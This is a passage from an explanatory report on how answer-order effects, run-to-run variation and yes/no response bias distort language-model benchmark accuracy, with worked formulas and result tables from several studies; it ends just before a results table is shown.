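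Across the models and benchmarks that Ok and colleagues tested, the flip rate fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95 (−1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). The limit explains only part of this. It had no effect on four-option benchmarks where accuracy was 75% or less, yet the correlation there was still −0.88. On two-option benchmarks, however, the limit could explain the whole relationship.

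Positional skew correlated much more weakly with accuracy (−0.33) and depended more on letter preferences. When Ok and colleagues estimated a model's letter preference from 5% of the questions, the answers that flipped on the other 95% mostly skewed towards the same letters.

The pooled spread can improve even as a model changes its answers more often. Ok and colleagues compared base models with versions that developers had trained further, for example to follow instructions. Where the changes in pooled spread and flip rate were both statistically clear, they went in opposite directions in about one comparison in six.

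### Dividing out a letter preference

Zheng and colleagues proposed a repair called PriDe, which estimates a model's letter preference and removes it. PriDe treats the probability of a letter as the product of a preference for the letter, called the prior, and a belief about the option it labels:

P(letter i) ∝ prior(letter i) × belief(option shown at letter i).

To estimate the prior, the evaluator asks a question in every rotation and averages the logarithm of each letter's probability. Every option visits every letter, so the beliefs add the same amount to each letter's average and drop out when the results are rescaled to sum to 1:

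prior(letter i) ∝ exp[average over rotations of log P(letter i)].

The evaluator does this for a small share of the questions, such as 5%, averages the priors, and divides the model's probabilities on the remaining questions by that average. The model needs to see each remaining question in only one option order, and no step uses the answer key.

Suppose the estimated prior is 0.40 for A and 0.20 for each of the other letters, and on a new question the model gives A to D probabilities of 0.42, 0.35, 0.13 and 0.10. Dividing each probability by its letter's prior gives 1.05, 1.75, 0.65 and 0.50. Rescaled to sum to 100%, these are 27%, 44%, 16% and 13%, so the model's answer changes from A to B.

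PriDe mainly reduces positional skew. It applies the same average prior to every question and does nothing to make a question's answers agree across rotations. In tests by Ok and colleagues, some questions stopped flipping, but almost as many started.

### Combining an order with its reversal

Another fix is to ask each question twice, with the options in reverse order the second time, then multiply each option's two probabilities and pick the option with the largest product. Ok and colleagues call this the reversal product. For example, one MMLU question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, and the correct answer is 76. Suppose a model gives these probabilities.

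| Option | Original order | Reversed order | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.45 (at A) | 0.30 (at D) | 0.135 |
| 76 | 0.40 (at B) | 0.45 (at C) | 0.180 |
| 22 | 0.10 (at C) | 0.10 (at B) | 0.010 |
| 23 | 0.05 (at D) | 0.15 (at A) | 0.0075 |

The model picks 75 in the original order and 76 in the reversed one. The product picks 76 whichever order comes first.

Reversing the options swaps A with D and B with C. A preference that declines steadily from A to D cancels, because each option gets a high-preference letter once and a matching low-preference letter once. A preference for the outer letters (A and D) over the inner ones (B and C) does not cancel, because an option at A moves to D, which is also an outer letter. This is one reason the reversal product only partly reduces the skew.

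The next table shows how well the repairs worked on benchmarks with at least three options. The accuracy range is the difference between a model's highest and lowest accuracy when every correct answer is placed at A, then at B, and so on. A ranking reversal occurs when a pair of models swaps places after the rotation changes.

| | No repair | PriDe | Reversal product | PriDe, then reversal product |
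|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that stop flipping | | 3.5% | 15.9% | 16.7% |
| Questions that start flipping | | 2.7% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Change in positional skew (geometric mean) | | −32% | −24% | −37% |
| Accuracy range, in points | 16.7 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| Pairs of models with a ranking reversal | 15.4% | 15.4% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Change in accuracy, in points | | +0.5 | +2.8 | +2.9 |
| Change in questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation, in points | | +0.3 | +6.2 | +6.6 |

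PriDe and the reversal product narrowed the accuracy range by similar amounts, but only the reversal product made answers much more stable and reduced ranking reversals. Using both narrowed the accuracy range the most.

The last row shows a drawback of the reversal product, since about two in five of the questions that stopped flipping settled on a wrong option. Suppose that, in the example above, 75 had probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40 in the two orders, and 76 had 0.35 and 0.45. The products would be 0.200 for 75 and about 0.158 for 76. Before the repair, the model would have been right in one of the two orders. Afterwards it would wrongly choose 75 in both, but the flip rate would still fall.

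In nine out of ten of these errors, the wrong option was already the model's most frequent choice across the orders before the repair. Average accuracy also rose, because the model settled on the right answer more often than on a wrong one.

Developers can also build a model whose answers don't depend on the order of the options. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) tests a method called tree attention, in which the model processes each option with the question but without access to the other options. Every option gets the same position in the input, so reordering has no effect. Applying the method to an already trained 1.7-billion-parameter model lowered average accuracy by 1.1 points, but using it in training as well avoided the loss. Evaluators who test someone else's model through an online service cannot make this change.

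### From the 2023 gaps to current models

Zheng and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2023 by moving the correct answer to every MMLU question to the same letter. The table shows how accuracy changed.

| Model | Original order | Key at A | Key at B | Key at C | Key at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Falcon-40B-instruct | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
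| Llama-2-70B | 64.0% | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

With the options in their original order, GPT-3.5 scored 14 points higher than LLaMA-30B, but when the correct answer was always option A, it scored 3 points lower. LLaMA-30B's accuracy varied by 27 points depending on the position of the correct answer, so moving that answer changed whether the model was right on at least 27% of the questions.

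Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with newer models, from Qwen3-1.7B to DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Their four prompts asked for either a direct answer or step-by-step reasoning, with or without five solved examples. The table gives the accuracy range on MMLU in percentage points, with the models' built-in thinking modes off.

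| Model | Direct | Direct, with examples | Reasoning | Reasoning, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The effect is much smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-3.5, whose range was 13.3 points with direct answers and no examples. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to scale. Qwen3-1.7B is clearly the least stable model, but size does not explain the rest of the table well. DeepSeek-V4 had a wider range than the far smaller Qwen3-8B with direct answers and no examples.

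The prompt often mattered more than model size. With step-by-step reasoning and no examples, every model's range was about 5 points or less. Most models had narrower ranges than with direct answers, but DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 1.6 to 3.4 points and GPT-5.2's stayed at 3.6. Solved examples sometimes made the bias worse. With direct-answer examples, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B. Li and colleagues suggest that the examples can add their own bias, for instance if their correct answers are spread unevenly across the letters.

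Because gains and losses can cancel, these results show that average accuracy has become steadier, not how many individual answers still change.

### Languages other than English

The improvement is less consistent outside English. Li and colleagues tested the models on 1,425 translated MMLU questions in each of four other languages, using the reasoning prompt without examples. The accuracy ranges, again in points, were as follows.

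| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

GPT-5.2's range of 20.8 points in Chinese is far too large to come from the choice of questions alone, but it might reflect something other than the model's preferences. The score depends on whether the letter extracted from each response matches the key, so an extraction program that wrongly picked one letter too often in Chinese responses would produce a similar gap. Checking some of the responses by hand would show whether this happened.

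No single language is hard for every model. Qwen3-32B was steady in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish but varied by 29.5 points in Arabic, while DeepSeek-V4 stayed within 3.4 points in every language. A model's result in one language, including English, is therefore a poor guide to its behavior in others.

### Are thinking models immune?

Li and colleagues conclude that thinking models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, are "nearly immune to position bias". Their multiple-choice tests used two models from one developer, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek-V4's accuracy was already nearly even across answer positions with thinking off, so thinking could not reduce the bias much, and it lowered overall accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2 had more room to improve, and its accuracy did vary less across positions with thinking on. This is encouraging, but one clear improvement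 is not enough to support a claim about thinking models in general.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found the opposite in a different kind of test. When four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters explained their reasoning before making economic choices, the estimated position bias grew in three of them, from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1, for example. In the fourth, Qwen 3, it changed direction and became larger. This shows that writing out reasoning is not enough by itself to remove the bias. It does not refute the finding about DeepSeek-V3.2, because these models are small and the test measured preferences, such as aversion to risk, rather than knowledge.

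Another difficulty is that newer closed models can give different answers to the same prompt. To account for this, Ok and colleagues asked three OpenAI models 535 MMLU questions in each rotation of the options, then repeated the original order. The models had to reply with one letter.

| Model | Flip rate over four rotations | Answers that differ when the order is repeated | Answers that differ between two orders |
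|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6-luna | 34.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% |

For GPT-6.1-sol and GPT-5.6-terra, reordering the options changed about as many answers as repeating the question unchanged. Only GPT-6-luna changed its answers clearly more often after reordering than after repetition. Without the repeated run, an evaluator might have attributed all of GPT-6-luna's 34.2% flip rate to option order. Ok and colleagues also found no clear preference for any letter in these three models.

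In a reversal test by Song and colleagues, GPT-6.1-sol changed one answer in ten. The test had no repeated run. Its questions came from only five MMLU subjects, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

Small position preferences also remain in other tests of recent models. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), a Claude model chose among five options in random order and picked the first 22.1% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if order had no effect. With 29,580 answers, that difference is statistically clear. On questions about videos, *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse had no measurable preference for the first option but chose the last one too rarely.

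### Models that only choose

Order effects are still large in decision models, which return a probability for each supplied option in a single pass and write no text. Companies use them for quick choices, such as routing a customer's request to the right department. Liu and colleagues tested ten of these models, including OpenAI's Decisions API. On MMLU-Pro, the share of questions that a model got right in every order tested was between 13.5% and 64.2% lower than its average accuracy.

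The loss grew with the number of options. When sorting requests by purpose, the Decisions API lost 2.2% of its average accuracy with four options and 55.8% with 151. Part of this growth comes from the measure. Liu and colleagues tested as many orders as there were options, so with 151 options a question counted as correct only if the model got it right in all 151 orders. If a model had a 99.5% chance of being right in each order, and its errors were independent, it would get 98% of questions right in all orders with four options but only 47% with 151. Testing the same number of orders at every list length would show how much of the loss comes from the longer list.

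## How a steady accuracy can hide changing answers

A model that scores 72% with the options in one order and 72% in another may have kept all its answers or changed more than half of them. The equal scores show only that it gained as many correct answers as it lost.

### The arithmetic of cancellation

Take a model's answers to the same N questions in two settings. Let L be the number of losses (right, then wrong), G the number of gains (wrong, then right) and S the number of switches from one wrong option to another. Then

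change in accuracy = (G − L)/N

share of answers changed = (L + G + S)/N.

Losses and gains cancel in the first formula and add up in the second. S is missing from the first because accuracy treats all wrong options alike. On yes/no questions S is always 0, since there is only one wrong answer.

When Song and colleagues reversed the options of 1,700 questions, GPT-6.1-sol's accuracy changed by about a third of a percentage point ((62 − 56)/1,700), while 10% of its answers changed ((56 + 62 + 52)/1,700). The table adds two decision models. Jev is a commercial model from TypeSafe, and AutoTrust-JEV-9B is one of twelve models in the study built to reproduce Jev's behaviour.

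| Model | Losses | Gains | Wrong-to-wrong switches | Change in accuracy, in points | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 56 | 62 | 52 | +0.35 | 10% |
| Jev 1.14 | 113 | 120 | 176 | +0.41 | 24% |
| AutoTrust-JEV-9B | 167 | 170 | 377 | +0.18 | 42% |

AutoTrust-JEV-9B had the smallest change in accuracy and by far the most changed answers. More than half of those answers changed from one wrong option to another, which doesn't affect accuracy.

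GPT-6.1-sol mostly changed answers that had been wrong. It changed 114 of its 485 wrong answers (24%) and 56 of its 1,215 correct ones (5%).

Accuracy limits how many answers can change, just as it limits the flip rate. With two orders, the share of changed answers cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates. GPT-6.1-sol had error rates of about 28% in both orders, so up to 57% of its answers could have changed. A model with 98% accuracy in both orders could change at most 4% of its answers.

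### Eight orders of the same questions

The reversal was part of a larger experiment, in which Song and colleagues presented each of 1,700 questions with its options in the original order, in reverse and in six random orders. Of these questions, 1,200 were graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, with four to ten options and equal numbers of easy, middle and hard questions. The other 500 were law exam questions from LEXam, with 4, 8, 16 or 32 options. They tested two versions of Jev, the twelve reproductions and six generative models, which ran at low reasoning effort.

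Each option kept its identifier when it moved, so a fixed preference for one identifier would favour the same option in all eight orders and could not by itself change an answer. In a rotation test, by contrast, the options move while the letters stay in place.

Every model's accuracy was steady across the eight orders. It varied by about 1.5 points for each version of Jev, which scored near 50%, and by 1.1 to 2.6 points for the generative models, which scored between about 56% and 72%.

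To see what happened to individual correct answers, Song and colleagues calculated retention, the share of initially correct answers that stay correct in every later order:

retention after t orders = (questions right in all of orders 1 to t) / (questions right in order 1).

A question still counts as lost if the model gets it wrong once and later gets it right again. Multiplying retention by the accuracy in the first order gives the all-settings accuracy.

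Models also differ in which questions they get right at first, and a model that gets many hard ones right has more correct answers that are likely to become wrong when the order changes. The last column of the table therefore covers only the 487 questions that both versions of Jev and all six generative models answered correctly in the original order.

| Model | Retention, own correct answers | Retention, 487 shared questions |
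|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 88.9% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75.7% to 88.9% | 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 75.7% to 88.9% | 96.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.7% to 88.9% | 92.6% |
| Jev 1.13 | 73.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 64.1% | 84.8% |
| Jev 1.14 | 72.2% | 84.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 52.0% | 69.6% |

GPT-6.1-sol lost 135 correct answers over the eight orders, but only about eight of them were on the shared questions. The rest were on questions that at least one other model had missed from the start.

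Retention also depends on how many orders the evaluator tries. A model with an independent 98.3% chance of being right again in each of the seven later orders would also have a retention of about 89%. Most of Jev's losses came early. The two versions lost 105 and 113 correct answers from reversal alone, and only 11 and 8 more from the eighth order.

Models lost more of their initially correct answers on harder tests. On the hard SuperGPQA questions, both versions of Jev lost about 54%, GLM-5.3-Flash lost 59.5%, and the other five generative models lost between 14% and 36%. On 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, where Jev's accuracy was about 86%, its two versions lost 8.7% and 10.2%. On GPQA Diamond, where every question has four options, GPT-6.1-sol lost 3.3% and GLM-5.3-Flash lost 44.9%.

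### Repeating the question without reordering

Some of these answers would have changed even if the options had stayed in place. To measure this, Song and colleagues also sent every question eight times with its options in their original order. The next table compares the share of initially correct answers that became wrong at least once under each condition.

| Model | Eight repeats in one order | Eight different orders | Difference, in points |
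|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 42.1% | 48.0% | 5.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 32.3% | 35.9% | 3.6 |
| Jev 1.13 | 9.2% | 27.0% | 17.8 |
| Jev 1.14 | 8.8% | 27.8% | 19.0 |
| Twelve Jev reproductions | 0% to 1.3% | 23.2% to 64.2% | |

GLM-5.3-Flash lost almost half its correct answers when the order changed, but it lost nearly as many when nothing changed.

The same pattern appears when every changed answer counts, including switches between wrong options. For the six generative models, the share of questions with more than one chosen option was only 2.1 to 7.2 percentage points higher with eight orders than with eight repeats. For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, it was 46.3% with repeats and 51.1% with different orders. Most of the instability in these models was ordinary variation between requests.

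Reordering the options caused most of the decision models' changed answers. Jev's share of questions with changed answers rose by about 26 points, from 15.1% to 40.9% in version 1.13, and the reproductions' shares rose by 36 to 69 points. A reproduction returns the option with the highest probability, so it gives almost the same answers whenever the input is the same, and repetition makes it look extremely reliable. AutoTrust-JEV-27B-v1.1 chose the same option in all eight repeats of all 1,700 questions, yet lost 23% of its correct answers across the eight orders.

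The gap remained with three requests per condition instead of eight. Jev's excess was 18.5 to 21.7 points, compared with 0.6 to 6.6 for the generative models. Song and colleagues decline to call the gap a causal effect of order, and the comparison does not show which part of a decision model's design produces it. Order may still affect the generative models despite their small excess. It may shift the probabilities on a question whose answer already varies, but such a question counts as changed under both conditions.

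### Reasoning models on the law school test

Reasoning models changed far fewer answers on an easier test. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight of them 1,037 five-option questions from the Law School Admission Test, first in the original order and then in one shuffled order.

| Model | Original accuracy | Shuffled accuracy | Losses | Gains | Questions lost or gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
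| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 3 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 98.5% | 4 | 3 | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 5 | 6 | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.4% | 14 | 11 | 2.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 97.0% | 17 | 15 | 3.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.2% | 32 | 32 | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 63.1% | 130 | 129 | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 150 | 158 | 29.7% |

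The last two are small models that DeepSeek trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Their answers changed between right and wrong on 25% and 30% of the questions, compared with 0.5% to 6.2% for the six larger models. The total shares of changed answers are probably higher, because Ku did not count switches from one wrong option to another.

The larger models' answers are stable partly because their accuracy is high. GPT-5 had error rates of 1.2% and 1.3%, so at most 2.5% of its answers could have changed. QwQ-32B's accuracy stayed at 93.2% after the shuffle, but nearly half of its errors were on different questions. It got about 70 questions wrong in the original order, and after the shuffle it got 32 of those right and 32 others wrong.

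In Song and colleagues' reversal test, a newer model, GPT-6.1-sol, answered harder questions and switched between right and wrong on 118 of 1,700, or 6.9%. That is slightly above QwQ-32B's share, although GPT-6.1-sol had about four times the error rate and therefore much more room to change.

Ku concludes from the nearly equal losses and gains that the small models were answering randomly rather than following position, but following position can also produce equal losses and gains. If the correct answers were spread evenly, a program that always picked the first of five options would lose about 16% of the questions and gain another 16%.

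Two other results give Ku's interpretation better support. The models' answers fell about evenly on the five letters, which is evidence against a strong general preference for one position. The two small models also gave varying answers when the order stayed the same. DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B gave the same answer in all five samples on only 35% of the questions, and the Llama version on 45%. Ku did not run a second single pass in the original order to compare with the shuffled one, so the study cannot show how much variation the shuffle added.

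The questions also predate the models' training cutoffs, and a model that has memorised an answer may pick it whatever order the options are in. Ku repeated the shuffle on 77 questions released after those cutoffs. QwQ-32B changed between right and wrong on four of them, and none of the other five larger models did so on more than two. Memorisation therefore cannot be the only reason for the larger models' stability, although 77 questions are too few to detect small differences.

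### Consistency over ten repetitions

Even a model that answers at random can have a steady score. If a model had an independent 50% chance of being right on each of 5,000 questions in every run, its accuracy would vary between runs with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/5,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. Yet between any two runs, about half of the questions would change from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

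Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, looked for this behaviour by asking open models each question ten times without changing anything. They define consistency at a level c. A model is c-consistent on a question if it behaves like a guesser that succeeds with probability c on each attempt. The chance that a guesser with success rate r succeeds at least p times in M attempts is

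P(at least p of M) = sum over j from p to M of [M! / (j! (M − j)!)] × r^j × (1 − r)^(M − j).

They chose c = 0.99. A guesser with a 99% success rate gets at least nine out of ten right 99.6% of the time, so they count a question as consistent if the model gives the same answer at least nine times in ten. The definition refers to correct answers, but the rule applies to any answer the model repeats that often, right or wrong.

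A model can pass the test on a question without being 99% reliable on it. A model that gives its most common answer 90% of the time would pass on 74% of such questions, and one that does so 80% of the time would pass on 38%. The test therefore overstates how many questions have stable answers.

The results depended heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how often the program picks a token other than the most probable one. The table shows results for three models on MMLU-Redux, the corrected set of MMLU questions.

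| Model | Temperature | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation over ten runs, in points | Consistent questions | Accuracy on consistent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 59.0% | 0.4 | 53% | 81% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.0 | 42.8% | 0.6 | 11% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 0.3 | 64.5% | 0.2 | 79% | 73% |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 1.0 | 61.6% | 0.3 | 50% | 86% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3 | 80.5% | 0.1 | 98% | 81% |
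| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0 | 80.5% | 0.1 | 94% | 83% |

At a temperature of 1.0, Llama-3-8B's accuracy barely changed over ten runs, but the model answered only 11% of the questions consistently. Most small models gave consistent answers to between 50% and 85% of the questions, often at low temperatures. The three larger models, with roughly 50 to 70 billion parameters, reached 96% to 99% at their best temperatures. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the larger ones' training data may have included more of the questions.

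Pinhanez and colleagues report the last two columns as a pair, such as 0.94 | 11%. This prevents a misleading comparison, because a model can look very accurate on the questions it answers consistently if those are only the easiest ones.

Repeating a question with its options in the same order also fails to detect a preference for certain letters, since a program that always picked A would be perfectly consistent. On MedQA, a set of five-option medical questions, BioMistral-7B at a temperature of 1.0 was consistent on 35% of the questions and right on 20% of those, which is the accuracy expected from random guessing. A habit of picking certain letters could produce this result, but only changing the order of the options could confirm it.

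### Why unanimous answers can be wrong

Repeating or rewording a question exposes errors that appear only some of the time, but not a false belief, a missing fact or faulty reasoning that leads to the same option each time. It also cannot correct a mistake in the answer key.

A small model can often give the same wrong answer however a question is worded. Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, put 200 MedQA questions to five models in five wordings each. The temperature was 0, so that differences would come from the wording and not from random sampling. The two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 gave the same answer in all five wordings on 127 questions, and 77 of those answers (61%) were wrong. It was the most consistent of the five models on these 200 questions but the fourth most accurate.

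Stronger models also make stable errors. In the eight-order test by Song and colleagues, GPT-6.1-sol gave a unanimous answer on 80.9% of questions, and 21.5% of those answers were wrong. It therefore chose the same wrong option in all eight orders on about 17% of all questions, which is well over half of its errors. Between 36.7% and 37.9% of Jev's unanimous answers were wrong.

Unanimity is still some evidence of correctness. GLM-5.3-Flash's unanimous answers were right 82.2% of the time, far more often than its answers overall, but they covered only 35% of the questions. How much a user can trust a unanimous answer depends on the model and the test. MMLU-Pro's questions were easier for Jev, and more than 91% of its unanimous answers there were right.

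### When voting helps

If a model's answers vary, an evaluator or user can ask several times and take the most frequent answer. With enough attempts, this will be the option the model is most likely to pick on a single attempt. Voting therefore helps on questions where the model is most likely to pick the right option but doesn't always do so, and it hurts where the model is most likely to pick a wrong one.

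The right option can win a vote without a majority. If the model picks it 40% of the time and each of three wrong options 20% of the time, a vote over enough answers will almost always be right. If the model still picks the right option 40% of the time but picks one wrong option 50% of the time, a vote over many answers will almost always be wrong. With two options and five votes, a 60% chance of being right rises to 68%, and a 40% chance falls to 32%. On a test split equally between these two kinds of question, voting would not change the expected score.

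In the models that Song and colleagues tested, combining all eight orders raised accuracy above the single-order average by between 0.46 points, for GPT-6.1-sol, and 5.63 points, for GLM-5.3-Flash. GLM-5.3-Flash was the least stable of the generative models, but the right answer was its favourite across the orders often enough for combining them to help.

Voting does not always help much when a model changes its answers. Jev changed its answers on about 41% of the questions, but voting raised its accuracy by only about one point. On more than half of the law questions where its answer changed, Jev did not give the correct answer in any order, so voting could not have produced it.

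In the LSAT study, voting helped some strong models more than Ku suggests. GPT-5 got about 28 of the 1,037 questions wrong on its first attempt, and a vote over five attempts corrected 18 of them without making any correct answer wrong. About two-thirds of its first-attempt errors therefore did not recur in every sample, although Ku describes the leading models' errors as deterministic. For DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B, voting corrected 98 wrong answers but made 58 correct ones wrong, for a net gain of 3.9 points.

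Voting can also reject a right answer. Ku trained a version of the 7B model to score the quality of its own reasoning, then used the scores to choose one of five responses to each of the 77 newer questions. This method got 63.6% right, compared with 55.8% for voting. On the nine questions that it got right and voting got wrong, only one or two of the five responses had the right answer. The methods differ by six questions overall, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

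In theory, voting across different orders of the answer options has one advantage over voting across repeats of the same prompt, because it can cancel a preference for a position, which every repeat reproduces. Song and colleagues compared the two methods for Jev, using eight requests for each, and found no clear difference in final accuracy.

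## How a preference for yes or no distorts accuracy

Repeating a question does not reveal a response bias, whether it is toward yes or toward a particular letter. To detect a bias toward yes, an evaluator has to compare the model's answers on questions where yes is correct with its answers on questions where no is correct. Headline accuracy pools the two groups, so the score depends partly on the proportion of each in the benchmark.

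### How the mix of keys sets the score

Suppose a model is right on 90% of the questions whose key is yes and on 30% of those whose key is no. If q is the share of questions whose key is yes, then

accuracy = q × 0.90 + (1 − q) × 0.30.

The model's accuracy depends on how many questions have yes as the correct answer, even when its behaviour stays the same. It scores 72% if 70% of the correct answers are yes, 60% if half are, and 48% if 30% are. On BoolQ, where about 62% are yes, it would score 67%.

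Three other measures do not depend on the mix of yes and no keys. Here, a_yes is the model's accuracy on questions whose key is yes, and a_no is its accuracy on questions whose key is no.

response bias = a_yes − a_no

competence floor = the lower of a_yes and a_no

balanced accuracy = (a_yes + a_no)/2

The competence floor comes from *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026). The next table compares the example model with three others.

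| Model | a_yes | a_no | Response bias | Competence floor | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers yes | 1.00 | 0.00 | +1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Flips a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Example model | 0.90 | 0.30 | +0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Equally good on both keys | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The floor equals balanced accuracy minus half the size of the bias, so it falls when a model becomes less able or more biased. The example model has a lower floor than the coin, even though its answers carry some information and the coin's carry none. A floor below 0.5 therefore shows that a model does worse than chance on one of the two keys, but not that it is guessing.

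### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separately measures how well a model distinguishes questions whose correct answer is yes from those whose correct answer is no, and how readily it answers yes. The theory assumes that each question gives the model some amount of evidence for yes. This amount follows a bell curve for each kind of question, with a higher average when the correct answer is yes. The model answers yes whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold.

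The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, d′. The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres is the criterion, c. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas. Let H be the hit rate, the share of questions with the key yes that the model answers yes, and F the false-alarm rate, the share of questions with the key no that it answers yes. Then

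d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2,

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. A negative c means that the model says yes too readily, and a positive c means that it says yes too rarely.

The example model has a hit rate of 0.9. It is right on 30% of the questions whose correct answer is no, so its false-alarm rate is 0.7. Since z(0.9) = 1.28 and z(0.7) = 0.52, its sensitivity is 1.28 − 0.52 = 0.76 and its criterion is −(1.28 + 0.52)/2 = −0.90. The model only weakly distinguishes yes questions from no questions, and it has a strong bias towards answering yes.

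If the threshold moved to the midpoint and the sensitivity stayed at 0.76, the model would correctly answer about 65% of the questions whose correct answer is yes and about 65% of those whose correct answer is no. The table shows when this change would raise its accuracy.

| Share of keys that are yes | Always answers yes | Example model | Same sensitivity, no bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 72% | 65% |
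| 50% | 50% | 60% | 65% |
| 30% | 30% | 48% | 65% |

The biased model beats an equally sensitive, unbiased model by 7 points on the test where most keys are yes, but loses to it by 17 points on the test where most keys are no. Which model ranks higher on accuracy would therefore depend on the benchmark's mix of keys.

These figures assume that both bell curves have the same width, and a single hit rate and false-alarm rate are not enough to check this. The formulas also fail for a model that always says yes, because z(1) is infinite.

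Dong and colleagues report two models that scored almost the same for opposite reasons. The When2Call benchmark tests whether a model can tell when to call a software tool, so calling the tool corresponds to answering yes. Gemma-2-9B reached a balanced accuracy of 0.65 and Phi-3.5-mini 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many that did not need it. Making both models more likely to call the tool would help Gemma and hurt Phi.

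They also trained four models to shift their criterion towards acting and found no significant change in sensitivity, though the data could rule out a meaningful change for only two of the four. As the theory predicts, accuracy generally rose on tests where a model had been too reluctant to act, and fell or barely changed on tests where it had been too ready to act.

A model that strongly prefers one answer can score poorly even when it can tell the two classes apart. In a pilot study, Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked four commercial models whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI, and to rate their confidence. With each of five prompts, every model labelled at most 16% of the AI-written messages as AI. Yet Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings ranked an AI-written message as more likely to be AI than a human-written one in 69% to 90% of comparisons, depending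 on the prompt, where chance is 50%. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figure was only 20% to 34%. A misplaced threshold for answering "AI" can explain Claude's result, but not GPT-5.4-mini's below-chance ranking, because moving the threshold doesn't change the order of the ratings.

### Asking the opposite question

An evaluator can balance the correct answers by asking about each statement twice, worded once so that the answer is yes and once so that it is no. Hasan and colleagues did this for reasoning about words such as "probably", "might" and "must", with 14,320 prompts and 29 models. Each prompt gives one or two premises and asks about a conclusion. For example, if Savir must be at the party, then he is probably there, but if he only might be there, it does not follow that he probably is. The prompts include conclusions that follow and conclusions that do not, and ask about each kind both with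 and without a negation in the question.

| | "Is it true that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" | "Is it false that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion follows ("Savir must be at the party") | Yes | No |
| Conclusion does not follow ("Savir might be at the party") | No | Yes |

A model that always gives the same answer is right in two of the four cells. Here are the results for seven of the models, in percent except for the floors. The last column uses only the questions without negation.

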